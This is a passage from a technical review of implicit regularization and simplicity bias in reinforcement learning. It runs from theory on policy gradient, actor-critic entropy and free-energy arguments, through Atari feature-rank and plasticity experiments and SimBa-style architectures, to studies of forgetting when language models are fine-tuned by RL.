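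The minimum-norm proof for linear regression relies on every update being a combination of the training inputs. Here, every update is a combination of the states the controller visited, which can lie outside the span of the starting states. Razin and colleagues proved in general that the learned control is zero for any state orthogonal to every state visited in training. They also proved that if the system cycles through all its dimensions and the horizon is long, the learned controller can behave nearly perfectly from unseen starting states. With two dimensions, a horizon of 100 and a suitable learning rate, the error when starting from e2 is below 0.0004.

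For systems chosen at random, the guarantee is much weaker. It covers a single training step, and the largest step size it allows shrinks faster than exponentially with the horizon. With ten dimensions and a horizon of 2, the guaranteed improvement is about one part in 42,000. The paper's experiments suggest that the real effect is larger and also occurs in nonlinear systems with neural network controllers. The paper leaves open whether policy gradient minimizes some measure of complexity other than the norm.

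### A tendency towards varied actions

If behavior in new situations depends on what the agent visited, it matters whether training settles on one way of doing things or keeps several. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, studied an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy using the estimates of a value function that learns at the same time by TD. The method had no entropy bonus and no deliberate exploration, and it learned from one unbroken stream of experience. They compared its policy with the optimal policy of highest entropy, which picks evenly among the best actions in every state. With high probability, the KL divergence between the two never exceeds

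ln k + 1/(1 − γ)²,

where k is the number of actions and γ the discount. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in the features the agent observes, and that the policy starts out choosing all actions equally often.

For an arbitrary policy this divergence can be infinite, so a finite limit means that the agent always has some chance of taking each good action. But the limit is loose. With four actions and γ = 0.9, it is about 101. If every state had two equally good actions, this would still allow a policy that picked one of them with a probability below 10⁻⁸⁸. Hu and colleagues call the bias "weak" because it keeps the policy within some distance of the high-entropy one but doesn't make the two converge.

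Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, identified the exact end point for an idealized method. Natural policy gradient measures the length of a training step by how much the action probabilities change, and not by how much the weights change. With a separate adjustable probability for every action in every state, exact gradients and tiny steps, each probability grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to

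(current probability) × (advantage of the action),

where the advantage is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. They proved that training converges to the optimal policy closest to the starting one, by a KL divergence averaged over the states that the final policy visits. If the starting policy is uniform, this is an optimal policy with the highest entropy along its path.

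In the three-by-three grid with a discount of 0.9, such an agent ends up using all six shortest routes. It takes each of the two routes along the edges about 17% of the time and each of the other four about 16%, so it never stops visiting the top-left square.

This result depends on the version of policy gradient. Suppose there is a single state with three actions. The first two give a reward of 1 and the third gives 0, and their starting probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. Under natural policy gradient, the two good actions always have the same advantage, so their probabilities stay in a ratio of three to one and end at 75% and 25%. Ordinary policy gradient adjusts a number θ for each action, with probabilities proportional to e^θ. Each θ changes at a rate proportional to the action's probability times its advantage, so the more common of the two good actions gains faster. The difference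 e^(−θ1) − e^(−θ2) stays constant during training, so θ2 stays below a fixed bound while θ1 grows without limit, and the first action's probability slowly approaches 100%.

So ordinary policy gradient can turn a mild initial preference into a fixed one, even when the alternative is just as good. Both methods start from whatever the initial policy favors and differ in how much of its variety they keep, so neither outcome is a preference for simple policies as such.

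### The free energy formula for policies

Elliott and colleagues have the most direct theory of simplicity in reinforcement learning. They replace the loss in the supervised free energy formula with regret, the difference between the best possible expected return and the policy's own. Their idealized learner gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to

(prior probability) × e^(−n × estimated regret)

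after n episodes. This is the idea of conditioning on success from the debate above, in a precise form. The preference for simplicity doesn't have to be put in by hand, because it comes from the volume of weights around each solution.

The episodes may come from older versions of the policy. To estimate the regret of a new candidate, the learner weights each episode by the probability that the candidate would choose the episode's actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would. If an episode has four moves, and the old policy gave each a probability of 0.5 while the candidate gives each 0.9, the episode's weight is (0.9/0.5)⁴ ≈ 10.5. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the learner doesn't need them.

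The theorem then gives, for the region around a solution,

free energy ≈ n·regret + LLC·log n,

so, as in supervised learning, the learner should switch abruptly from simple policies to more complex ones with lower regret as n grows. Two assumptions matter most:

- No possible episode earns more than the best *expected* return from its starting state. This holds in deterministic environments if the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails for a bet that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, because a lucky episode beats the expected 0.5.
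- Near the solution, the variance of the estimated change in regret is at most a constant times the true change. This follows from the first assumption at an optimal policy, but it needs separate proof at a suboptimal local minimum.

The second assumption is the problematic one, because the early, simple policies that the theory is supposed to explain are suboptimal. The theorem also applies to these policies only if they are local minima, and a plateau that gradient descent can leave by going downhill is not a local minimum.

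To see whether real training behaves this way, Elliott and colleagues trained a 15-layer convolutional network by basic policy gradient to move a mouse to a piece of cheese. The grid was 13×13 including its walls, with 121 open squares. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest, with a discount of 0.98. The environment has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the regret exactly. They estimated the LLC by sampling weights near those of the trained network. In 25 runs, training typically went through three phases:

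| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret stayed almost level within each phase. Between phases, it dropped quickly and the LLC rose just as quickly. For example, if regret were 0.1 lower in phase 2 than in phase 1, the idealized learner would switch after about 8,900 episodes, according to the formula with these LLC values.

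The discount also affected the path of training. Arriving ten moves late reduces the return by 10% at a discount of 0.99 and by 26% at 0.97, so networks gain less from leaving phase 1 at the higher discount. Networks did take longer to reach phase 2 at higher discounts, and in some settings at 0.99 they went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

During the second half of phase 3, the LLC drifted down in every run, though the policy hardly changed. The LLC therefore depends partly on how the weights represent a policy, and two networks with the same behavior can have different LLCs. In phase 1, the policy with the lowest LLC chooses its actions at random, so a policy can be simple by this measure without being predictable.

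The experiment agrees with the theory's prediction, but as Elliott and colleagues acknowledge, the link between the idealized learner and actual training is still unproved, as it is for supervised learning. Policy gradient uses each batch of episodes for a single update, whereas the idealized learner takes all the episodes into account. Other explanations also predict a similar staircase. In deep matrix factorization, for example, gradient descent from a small initialization adds one direction at a time because of its dynamics, not because some solutions have more volume around them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a case where the policy with more volume around it isn't the one that gradient descent reaches first.

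### Efficient reasoning needs easy cases

The theories so far explain little about which policies a language model learns when it has to reason in several steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a small version of this problem. The input lists the links of two separate chains in any order, followed by a starting point on one of them. The model writes down one point after another until it reaches the end of a chain. It gets a reward of 1 if that chain contains the starting point, regardless of the route it took.

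The most efficient solution follows the links forward. But a model that usually steps backward, sometimes forward and almost never onto the other chain will also reach the right end after an extremely long walk. Both get nearly full reward. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that policy gradient finds the efficient solution if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The training time grows roughly with the square of the chain length, and the model then also handles starting points far from the end, even if it saw none in training. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behavior stays practically the same for a time that grows exponentially with the chain length.

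A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that each step goes forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which the model is equally likely to finish on either chain. From m steps away, it succeeds with probability

½ + ½·0.8^m.

The success rate is 82% for m = 2 and 50.0007% for m = 50. A small reduction in the chance of jumping raises the success rate about 1,800 times less for m = 50 than for m = 2. The reward for hard examples is close to a coin flip whatever the model does, so the gradient is almost zero.

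The theorem covers a transformer with a single linear attention layer, in which only the attention scores are trained, using exact gradients. It also assumes that pretraining has already made forward steps more likely than backward ones. The result depends a good deal on this last assumption, because policy gradient strengthens an existing preference. Policy gradient also favors efficiency, meaning short solutions, rather than simplicity in the sense of a short rule, since "step backward most of the time" is about as short a rule as "step forward".

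The need for easy cases also showed up in a real language model. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has about three billion weights, to solve systems of arithmetic equations, and tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15, mixed | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10, mixed | 91.6% |

Training on the exact type of problem in the test gave by far the worst result. Easy problems helped even when the researchers fixed the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems, so variety alone doesn't explain the gain. Training only on very easy problems also failed. On a version of the task where the relevant equations form a single chain, the model traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forward, without unnecessary steps, in 98 of 100 correct solutions.

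Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, found a related effect in an exactly solvable model. An agent learns to catch a target and gets most of its reward only for ending up close to it. If E is the squared distance between the agent's aim and the target, measured relative to the reach of its random exploration, then E shrinks at a rate proportional to E·e^(−E/2). The exponential factor is about 8,000 times smaller at E = 20 than at E = 2, so a poor initial aim can delay learning almost indefinitely. When the situation varies a lot from episode to episode, the agent's weights temporarily grow, its movements spread out more, and some of them land near the target. This variety helps in the same way as easy examples, and learning time no longer grows exponentially.

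In their model, adding more time steps hardly slows learning, whereas longer chains prevent learning in the reasoning task. This is probably because the agent's final position is the sum of its moves, so one bad move has a limited effect. In the reasoning task, a single jump to a random place on the chains undoes everything the model did before it.

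## Experiments on agents trained from scratch

According to the theorems on value learning, bootstrapping should lower a network's feature rank and make its features for successive states more alike. Researchers have looked for both effects mainly in agents that play Atari games, a standard test made up of old video games. Most of that work dates from 2020 to 2022, and network designs have changed a good deal since.

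### Feature rank in value networks

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues trained DQN offline on recorded play. DQN is a Q-learning agent that estimates the value of each joystick move from the screen image. After an early period of learning, the effective rank of its 512 features fell until only 20 to 100 directions were still active, and the agent's score generally fell too. Training on four times as much data didn't prevent the decline.

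Agents that learned while playing had the same problem if they trained more on each experience. DQN normally makes one update for every four moves. With more updates per move, the rank fell earlier and the scores were worse, so agents couldn't learn more from their data just by training on it longer.

The researchers used a small grid world, where they could calculate the optimal values exactly, to test whether the lost directions mattered. They kept the network's features and refitted only the last layer to these values. The error of the best fit grew as the rank fell, much as in the corridor example, where a single remaining feature couldn't express the new values.

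Control experiments suggested that bootstrapping caused the rank to collapse. The rank didn't collapse when the network learned from actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets. It still collapsed when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy, so a changing policy isn't necessary. It also collapsed when every round of fitting began with a newly initialized network, so accumulated damage to old weights can't be the whole explanation.

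### Feature similarity and the DR3 penalty

In *DR3*, Kumar and colleagues trained value networks on 1% of the recorded play from two Atari games, using four kinds of target. They measured the similarity between the features of successive state-action pairs by their dot product.

| Method | Target for each recorded move | Similarity of successive features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised regression | The return that followed in the recording | Stays low |
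| Offline SARSA | Reward plus the estimate for the recorded next action | Stays low |
| TD learning | Reward plus the average estimate over actions the recorded policy might have taken | Rises |
| Q-learning | Reward plus the highest estimate for any next action | Rises |

Offline SARSA and TD learning estimate the same values and differ only in whether the next action always comes from the data. This difference alone determined whether the similarity rose, as the regularizer R_TD predicts. With Q-learning, the similarity kept rising after the average value estimate leveled off, so runaway value estimates don't explain the rise.

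Next, the researchers started from a network that already played well and had low similarity. Further training made it play worse almost immediately and raised the similarity, although the TD error stayed small. The same happened with CQL, an offline method that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data.

The remedy, also called DR3, adds the dot products to the loss as a penalty:

loss of the original method + c · Σ φ(current pair) · φ(next pair).

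Kumar and colleagues tested it on 17 Atari games with CQL and with REM, which trains several value estimates together. These are normalized scores averaged over the whole of training, so they also reflect how well an agent keeps what it has learned:

| Training data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of the recordings | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
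| Earliest 10%, when the recorded agent played worse | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The reported overall gain from DR3 was 25% for CQL and 160% for REM. On six tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot must get through a maze, CQL's average score rose from 32 to 53 after two million updates. But DR3 didn't make training fully stable, and the Atari agents still lost some of their peak performance.

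The DR3 penalty also reduced the loss of rank, though it has no term for rank. An earlier penalty aimed directly at rank raised CQL's median score by 14.1%, compared with 31.5% for DR3. This suggests large dot products are closer to the cause of the problem than low rank is.

However, the dot product of two feature vectors depends on their lengths as well as their similarity. If both vectors double in length, their dot product quadruples while the angle between them stays the same. The penalty may therefore work partly by keeping the feature vectors short, which matters for the later architectures that hold that length constant.

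### When the rank does not collapse

*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested the link between rank and performance across a much wider range of settings. With a single algorithm and a few learning rates, Atari agents with a higher rank scored better. When the study included more kinds of network and training settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed.

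Much of the late collapse came from dead units, ReLUs that output zero on all the data. They receive no gradient, so they usually stay dead. If 450 of 512 units are dead, the rank can't exceed 62. Higher learning rates and smaller batches produced more dead units.

Bootstrapping makes a collapse in rank more likely, but a collapse can also happen without it. Behavior cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning that copies the recorded actions, also lost rank and performed badly at high learning rates. At standard settings, though, it kept its rank while DQN did not, and TD methods collapsed at lower learning rates than behavior cloning did.

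The activation function also mattered. On a level from DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional games, agents with an LSTM built from tanh units never showed the late collapse. When the researchers replaced tanh with ReLU, the rank collapsed there too. On the Atari game Gravitar, ReLU networks with an above-median rank scored 1.15 higher on a normalized scale than those below the median, but the difference was only 0.19 for tanh networks.

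A high rank did not by itself improve performance. An additional training loss could prevent the collapse on Atari, but it made the agents play worse when it was strong enough to do so. DQN had a lower rank than behavior cloning, yet it scored higher and was more robust to shifted or rescaled screen images.

Gulcehre and colleagues also found that DQN's rank often fell twice. It could drop to a single digit within a handful of updates, while the agent learned simple behavior, and it then rose as the behavior became more complex. This early fall did no harm and resembles the simplicity bias of supervised learning, where networks fit simple functions first. The second, later fall often came with a collapse in the score. Since units are dying at that point, a low rank is better evidence of damage than of a simple rule that fits the data.

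Feature rank also doesn't measure how far an update in one state carries over to others. Lyle and colleagues, whose theory predicts that TD learning fits non-smooth patterns first, found that on tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained by TD learning generalized less between states than randomly initialized networks or those trained by policy gradient. The TD-trained networks seem to have treated states too separately, whereas the DR3 experiments found features that were too similar. As with the theorems, the two findings may describe different stages of training.

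### Loss of plasticity

Plasticity loss is the decline in a network's ability to fit new targets as training goes on. In supervised learning, the network usually starts from random weights and keeps the same targets. An agent's value network starts each new round from weights that suited the previous targets, which may be a poor starting point for the new ones. For example, those weights may leave some units dead, and dead units can't contribute to learning anything new.

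The first remedies repaired the network during training. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset weights to new random values. A year later, Ghada Sokar and colleagues found that more and more units became inactive as agents trained, and proposed reinitializing only those. Resets can also erase useful knowledge, and relearning it takes a lot of compute in large networks. Repairing the weights may not be enough, because Kumar and colleagues found in 2020 that even fresh networks lost rank when they trained on bootstrapped targets.

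Wu and colleagues changed the data instead. Their theory, described earlier, blames part of the problem on new experience making up an ever smaller share of the total. Their method, sample weight decay, replays recent experiences more often, in proportion to

1 − age/T,

down to a fixed minimum. With T at 100,000 steps, the agent replays an experience from 25,000 steps ago three-quarters as often as a new one. Despite its name, the method doesn't shrink the network's weights. It improved three value-based algorithms, in one case on top of the SimBa architecture described below, and did especially well on difficult tasks with simulated humanoids.

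### Weight penalties and dropout

The comparison of regularizers by Liu and colleagues, in which a penalty on squared weights helped policy networks most often, covered three on-policy algorithms (A2C, TRPO and PPO) and one off-policy algorithm, SAC. They counted a result as an improvement if the average return, minus one standard deviation, beat the unregularized average and a minimum standard. A result counted as harm if the average plus one standard deviation was still below the unregularized average. The figures are percentages of cases, with nine robot control tasks per algorithm:

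| Regularizer | A2C improved | TRPO improved | PPO improved | SAC improved | All improved | All harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights (L2) | 33.3 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus | 77.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0 |
| Dropout | 0 | not usable | 44.4 | 55.6 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Batch normalization | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 13.9 | 66.7 |

Batch normalization, which relies on averages over the current batch of data, harmed almost only on-policy algorithms, and dropout harmed only those.

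The likely reason is that the agent chose its actions with the full network, but each update switched off random units. On-policy methods assume that the policy being updated is the one that produced the data, and here the two differed slightly.

Suppose the full network chose a move with probability 0.5, but with some units dropped out it gives the move a probability of 0.3. The move looks 40% less likely, although no learning has taken place. PPO compares these probabilities to keep each update from changing the policy too much, typically with a limit of about 20%. If the move turned out to be bad, PPO would therefore not discourage it any further. TRPO strictly limits how much the action probabilities can change at each step, and dropout alone exceeded that limit, so TRPO never made an update. SAC avoids this problem because it learns from actions that older policies chose.

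The weight penalty produced its clearest gain when PPO trained a simulated humanoid to move. The return rose from 3,485 to 8,148, and the norm of the policy's weights fell from 30.7 to 8.7. An entropy bonus also made the policy much more random but raised the return only to 3,805, so added randomness alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the unregularized agent had failed to learn the task properly at the default settings, so the penalty may have fixed a failing training run rather than simplified a successful policy.

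Liu and colleagues also tested which network to penalize. On six of the tasks, penalizing only the policy network helped in 58.3% of cases, compared with 16.7% for only the value network and 37.5% for both. Current designs instead mainly constrain the value network, which has become much larger.

### Levels the agent has not seen

Those agents faced the same tasks in training and testing. Two studies from 2018, which Liu and colleagues summarize, tested agents on versions of a game that they hadn't trained on. Jesse Farebrother and colleagues found that weight penalties and dropout sometimes helped DQN play modified versions of the Atari games it had trained on. Karl Cobbe and colleagues found that weight penalties, dropout, batch normalization and training on altered images all improved performance on unseen levels, and that an entropy bonus or occasional random actions helped more.

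The advantage of random behavior is hard to explain by a preference for simple functions. Random behavior takes the agent to a wider range of situations, and the theorem on linear controllers showed that an agent's behavior in new states can depend strongly on which states it visited in training.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues acted on the policy's function more directly. They trained agents with PPO on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. They added the penalty on effective degree described earlier to the policy network, so that its outputs would bend less as one screen image blended into another. The agents trained on 500 levels of each of four games and then played unseen levels. With the penalty, they reached higher final scores in three games (Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot) and learned faster in the fourth, Jumper.

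This is the most direct evidence here that a simpler policy can generalize better, because the penalty applies to the function itself, however the weights represent it. But the evidence comes from four games with three runs each, and the main results don't separate better generalization from better learning of the game overall. A smoother policy can also still follow a misleading cue, just as the same penalty left an image classifier relying on digits instead of vehicles.

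### SimBa and the critics that followed

In actor-critic methods such as SAC, the policy network is called the actor and the value network the critic. For years, making these networks larger often made agents worse. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, set out to change this with an architecture meant to have a strong simplicity bias. It has three main parts:

- The network rescales each observed number using a running average and spread, so that no input dominates because of its units.
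- A direct linear path runs from input to output, and each block adds a nonlinear correction to it.
- A final normalization keeps the last features at a consistent scale.

They measured simplicity bias by frequency. They gave randomly initialized networks two inputs, calculated the outputs on a grid of 90,000 points, and broke the resulting pattern into waves. The complexity score is

Σ (strength of wave × frequency) / Σ (strength of wave).

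A pattern's complexity is the average frequency of its waves, weighted by their strength. For example, a pattern with strength 3 at frequency 1 and strength 1 at frequency 5 has a complexity of 2. If both waves were equally strong, the complexity would be 3. The simplicity score is the average of 1/complexity over 100 random networks. SimBa scored higher than a plain network and two other recent designs.

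SimBa also performed better. As the researchers widened SAC's networks from 0.1 million to 17 million weights, the plain version got worse and the SimBa version kept improving. On hard tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, where the maximum return is 1,000, switching to SimBa raised the average return by 570 for SAC, 480 for DDPG (an older actor-critic method), and 170 for TD-MPC2 (which plans ahead with a learned model).

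SimBa also reversed the 2020 result on repeated training. Its performance improved as the number of updates per move rose from 2 to 16, even without resets. Resets improved it further, so the architecture had probably not eliminated plasticity loss.

The benefit of size came mostly from enlarging the critic. Enlarging the actor tended to reduce performance, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy may be a simpler function than the value function. Whether it is simpler depends on the task, as the corridor and button examples in the first section show.

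SimBa's successor, SimbaV2, comes from an overlapping team with a different explanation. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) rescale the weight vectors to length 1 after every update and keep the hidden features at length 1 too. The critic predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of a single number, and the agent rescales its rewards to keep the gradients steady. With one update per move, SimbaV2 had a normalized score of 0.848 over 57 control tasks, compared with 0.818 for the version of SimBa that used the most compute.

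Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to stable training. The sizes of the weights, features and gradients fluctuated widely in SimBa but stayed steady in SimbaV2, as did the effective learning rate. SimbaV2 also works without weight decay or resets, two of the earlier remedies.

Fixed feature lengths are also relevant to the DR3 results, because similarity can then increase only if the angle between features shrinks. A theorem in *DR3* gives a condition under which TD learning fails to converge when the features don't change during training, and features of length 1 can't meet that condition. SimbaV2's features do change and its critic has a different loss, so the theorem isn't a guarantee for it, but it offers a reason for fixing the lengths that is unrelated to simplicity.

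Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for tanh in *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations*. They apply it in the critic's first layer, so that an unfamiliar observation can't produce an arbitrarily large signal. They first scale the signals to an average size of 0.1, where tanh barely changes them, whereas it would shrink a signal of 1 to 0.76. For linear value functions, they proved a smaller upper bound on the variance of the TD update, but this doesn't prove that the variance itself is lower. The full method, which also includes shortcuts between layers and a modified value target, matched or beat strong alternatives on many control tasks.

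### Simpler functions or stabler training

The case for simplicity in SimBa rests mainly on a correlation between its simplicity score and performance. The score is measured on untrained networks with two inputs, while the agents observe many more. Lee and colleagues used untrained networks because the data changes during training, which makes it hard to compare architectures fairly afterward. But linear paths and normalization also make large networks easier to train, so a correlation across a few architectures can't show whether simplicity or easier training produced the higher returns.

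More stable training seems to explain most of the gains in value networks better than a preference for simple functions does. SimbaV2 improved on SimBa through changes designed to keep the size of its signals and updates steady. Sample weight decay improved SimBa without changing its architecture. A preference for simple functions could also have played a role, but it isn't needed to explain either result.

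The most direct attempt to distinguish the explanations comes from Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They freeze the critic's large matrices at their random starting values and train only a low-rank change to each one:

W = W₀ + B·A.

This restricts what the critic can learn, but W itself can still have full rank, so it isn't the same as lowering the network's feature rank.

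They tested the method with SimbaV2 and another large critic on seven humanoid and dog tasks, and with a third set-up on six robotics tasks. Low-rank changes gave the best or nearly the best returns on most of them. Randomly removing 85% or 90% of the critic's weights before training also helped, but less. In a dog-running task, the low-rank critic had the lowest TD error on experiences held out from training. In a task with a humanoid robot on rough ground, it had the highest return but not the lowest held-out error, so better generalization of the value estimates can't fully explain the gains.

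Zhuang and colleagues also built a small test, a chain of 15 states with two actions and a reward at the right-hand end. Training all the weights gave the lowest error when the critic learned directly from the true values, but restricting weight changes to rank one gave the lowest error when it learned by bootstrapping. They conclude that the restriction helps by stabilizing the optimization, not by reducing the network's capacity.

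That conclusion is plausible, but the test changed both the targets and the data. The runs with true values covered all 30 combinations of state and action, which left nothing to generalize to. The bootstrapped runs had only 500 recorded moves from a random policy, so a bias toward simple functions could have helped where the data were sparse. Training on the true values of only those recorded moves would show whether the low-rank limit helps because the targets are bootstrapped or because the data are limited.

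## Studies of language models trained by reinforcement

The agents in the previous section started from random weights. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on text, when it can already answer many questions, so training may favor solutions close to that starting point instead of simple ones. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The trained policy is close to the base model (the model before this stage of training), meaning that it gives similar probabilities to the same answers.
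- The weights have changed little.
- The trained policy is a simple function.

A trained model can behave like its base model, have weights close to the base model's, or compute a simple function, and none of these properties implies another. A policy close to a complicated base model is itself complicated. A small change in the weights can change the answers a lot. A model that replies "yes" to every prompt computes a very simple function but is far from any useful base model.

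### Closeness predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns to reproduce example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a larger model to pick up a can with a simulated robot arm. For the language models they used GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They did not use a KL penalty, which would have kept the policy near the base model.

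Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could both reach high accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning weakened other abilities, while reinforcement learning hardly changed scores on unrelated benchmarks.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers built a small version of the problem. A network sees a handwritten digit and outputs one of ten labels, and any even label counts as correct for an even digit. They pretrained it on this task and on clothing images, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at the clothing. Then they fitted a curve to forgetting against each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

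| Change from the base model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the base model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the new model's answers | 0.93 |
| Change in the hidden activations, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The size of the change in the weights predicted it poorly, since some networks changed a lot without forgetting and others forgot after small changes.

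### A three-answer example

Suppose the base model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and both A and B earn a reward. Many policies are then always right. Their distance from the base model, averaged over the new policy's answers, is

KL = Σ (new probability) × ln(new probability / old probability).

| Final policy | A | B | C | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
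| Rewarded answers in their old proportions | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.22 |
| Equal split | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.37 |
| Always A | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Always B | 0 | 100% | 0 | 1.61 |

The always-correct policy nearest to the base model is the one we get by sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers. Any other always-correct policy has a KL divergence from the base model of ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 plus its divergence from the 75/25 split.

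On-policy training resembles this filtering, because it samples the model's own answers and reinforces the good ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match its labels, whatever they are. If another model wrote the labels and always chose B, training ends at a distance of 1.61.

Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with rewards of 0 and 1, policy gradient converges to the nearest policy that always earns the reward. But the proof treats training as repeatedly discarding the wrong answers and fitting the policy almost exactly to the rest. It also assumes a family of policies that neural networks don't generally form.

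Ordinary gradient steps from these starting probabilities increasingly favor A, as the section on policy gradient showed. By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, it gives A about 90% of the time and its KL is about 0.27. The KL then rises slowly towards 0.51. The policy it approaches isn't the nearest solution, but it is still much nearer than "always B".

If distance determines forgetting, supervised training with the right labels should preserve as much old ability as reinforcement learning does. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the distribution for those labels by taking the base model's probabilities for the correct answers and rescaling them to sum to one. Supervised training on labels drawn from this distribution preserved more of the old ability than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement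 matched the results of reinforcement learning.

The digit task also shows that the nearest solution needn't be simple. One supervised run used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit, which is about as short a rule as the task allows. That run caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, in which nothing favored that rule over a messy mixture of even labels.

### On-policy data or negative examples

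Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it pushes probability away from wrong answers. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) credits these negative examples for the reduced forgetting. They tested the idea on the science questions with four methods:

| Method | Learns from its own current answers | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
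|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Policy gradient on correct answers only | Yes | No | Low |
| SimPO, which compares given right and wrong answers | No | Yes | High |
| Supervised fine-tuning | No | No | High |

The source of the answers decided the outcome, and negative examples made little difference.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, describe the rival explanation differently, as a claim about how GRPO calculates the advantage of each answer. They tested that too, by comparing GRPO with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, the changes in percentage points were:

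| Method | Gain on arithmetic puzzles | Loss on other tasks | Gain on following instructions | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.5 | 36.4 | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 | 18.4 | 3.4 |

Models trained with REINFORCE learned much less on the puzzles than those trained with GRPO, but forgot just as little, so GRPO's calculation seems to mainly affect how much a model learns. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO didn't increase forgetting either, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

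Chen and colleagues also offer a reason why on-policy training preserves old knowledge. In their simulation, the ideal policy is a pair of bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the trained policy had only one bell curve, it had to leave the old position to reach the new one, and on-policy training forgot slightly more than supervised training. When it had two, on-policy training moved only the curve for the new task, while supervised training took probability from the old curve to cover the new target. A large language model presumably resembles the second case, since it has many separate skills.

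One of their results seems to conflict with the theory. They also trained models on correct answers that the base model had written before training began. Those answers come from the distribution that is nearest according to the theorem, so training on them should cause little forgetting, but it caused a lot. Perhaps the models learned the particular answers in the sample, which they saw twice, rather than the distribution they came from. When the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. KL divergence from the base model also did not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

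Learning from its own answers also limits what a model can learn. If the base model gives the right answer once in a million attempts, a run that samples 512 answers per step produces about one success every 2,000 steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that training with such sparse rewards can't overcome this limit, but that a reward which accurately scores partial progress can teach behavior the base model almost never shows. How close a model stays to its base model therefore depends partly on the reward. With random rewards on a broad set of prompts, the model's answers became more random and its abilities collapsed, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically keep a model close to a good base model.

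Models trained by reinforcement also resemble the base model in their internal features. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represent random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. The base model scored 0.94 against the model trained by reinforcement and 0.56 against the supervised model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) likewise found that supervised fine-tuning created many features that the base model lacked and erased others, while reinforcement learning did little of either.

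### Sparse updates and rounding

In 2025 Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of a language model's weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, checked this on published models with a more careful test. They found that reinforcement learning had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights, compared with 81.2% to 99.4% for supervised fine-tuning.

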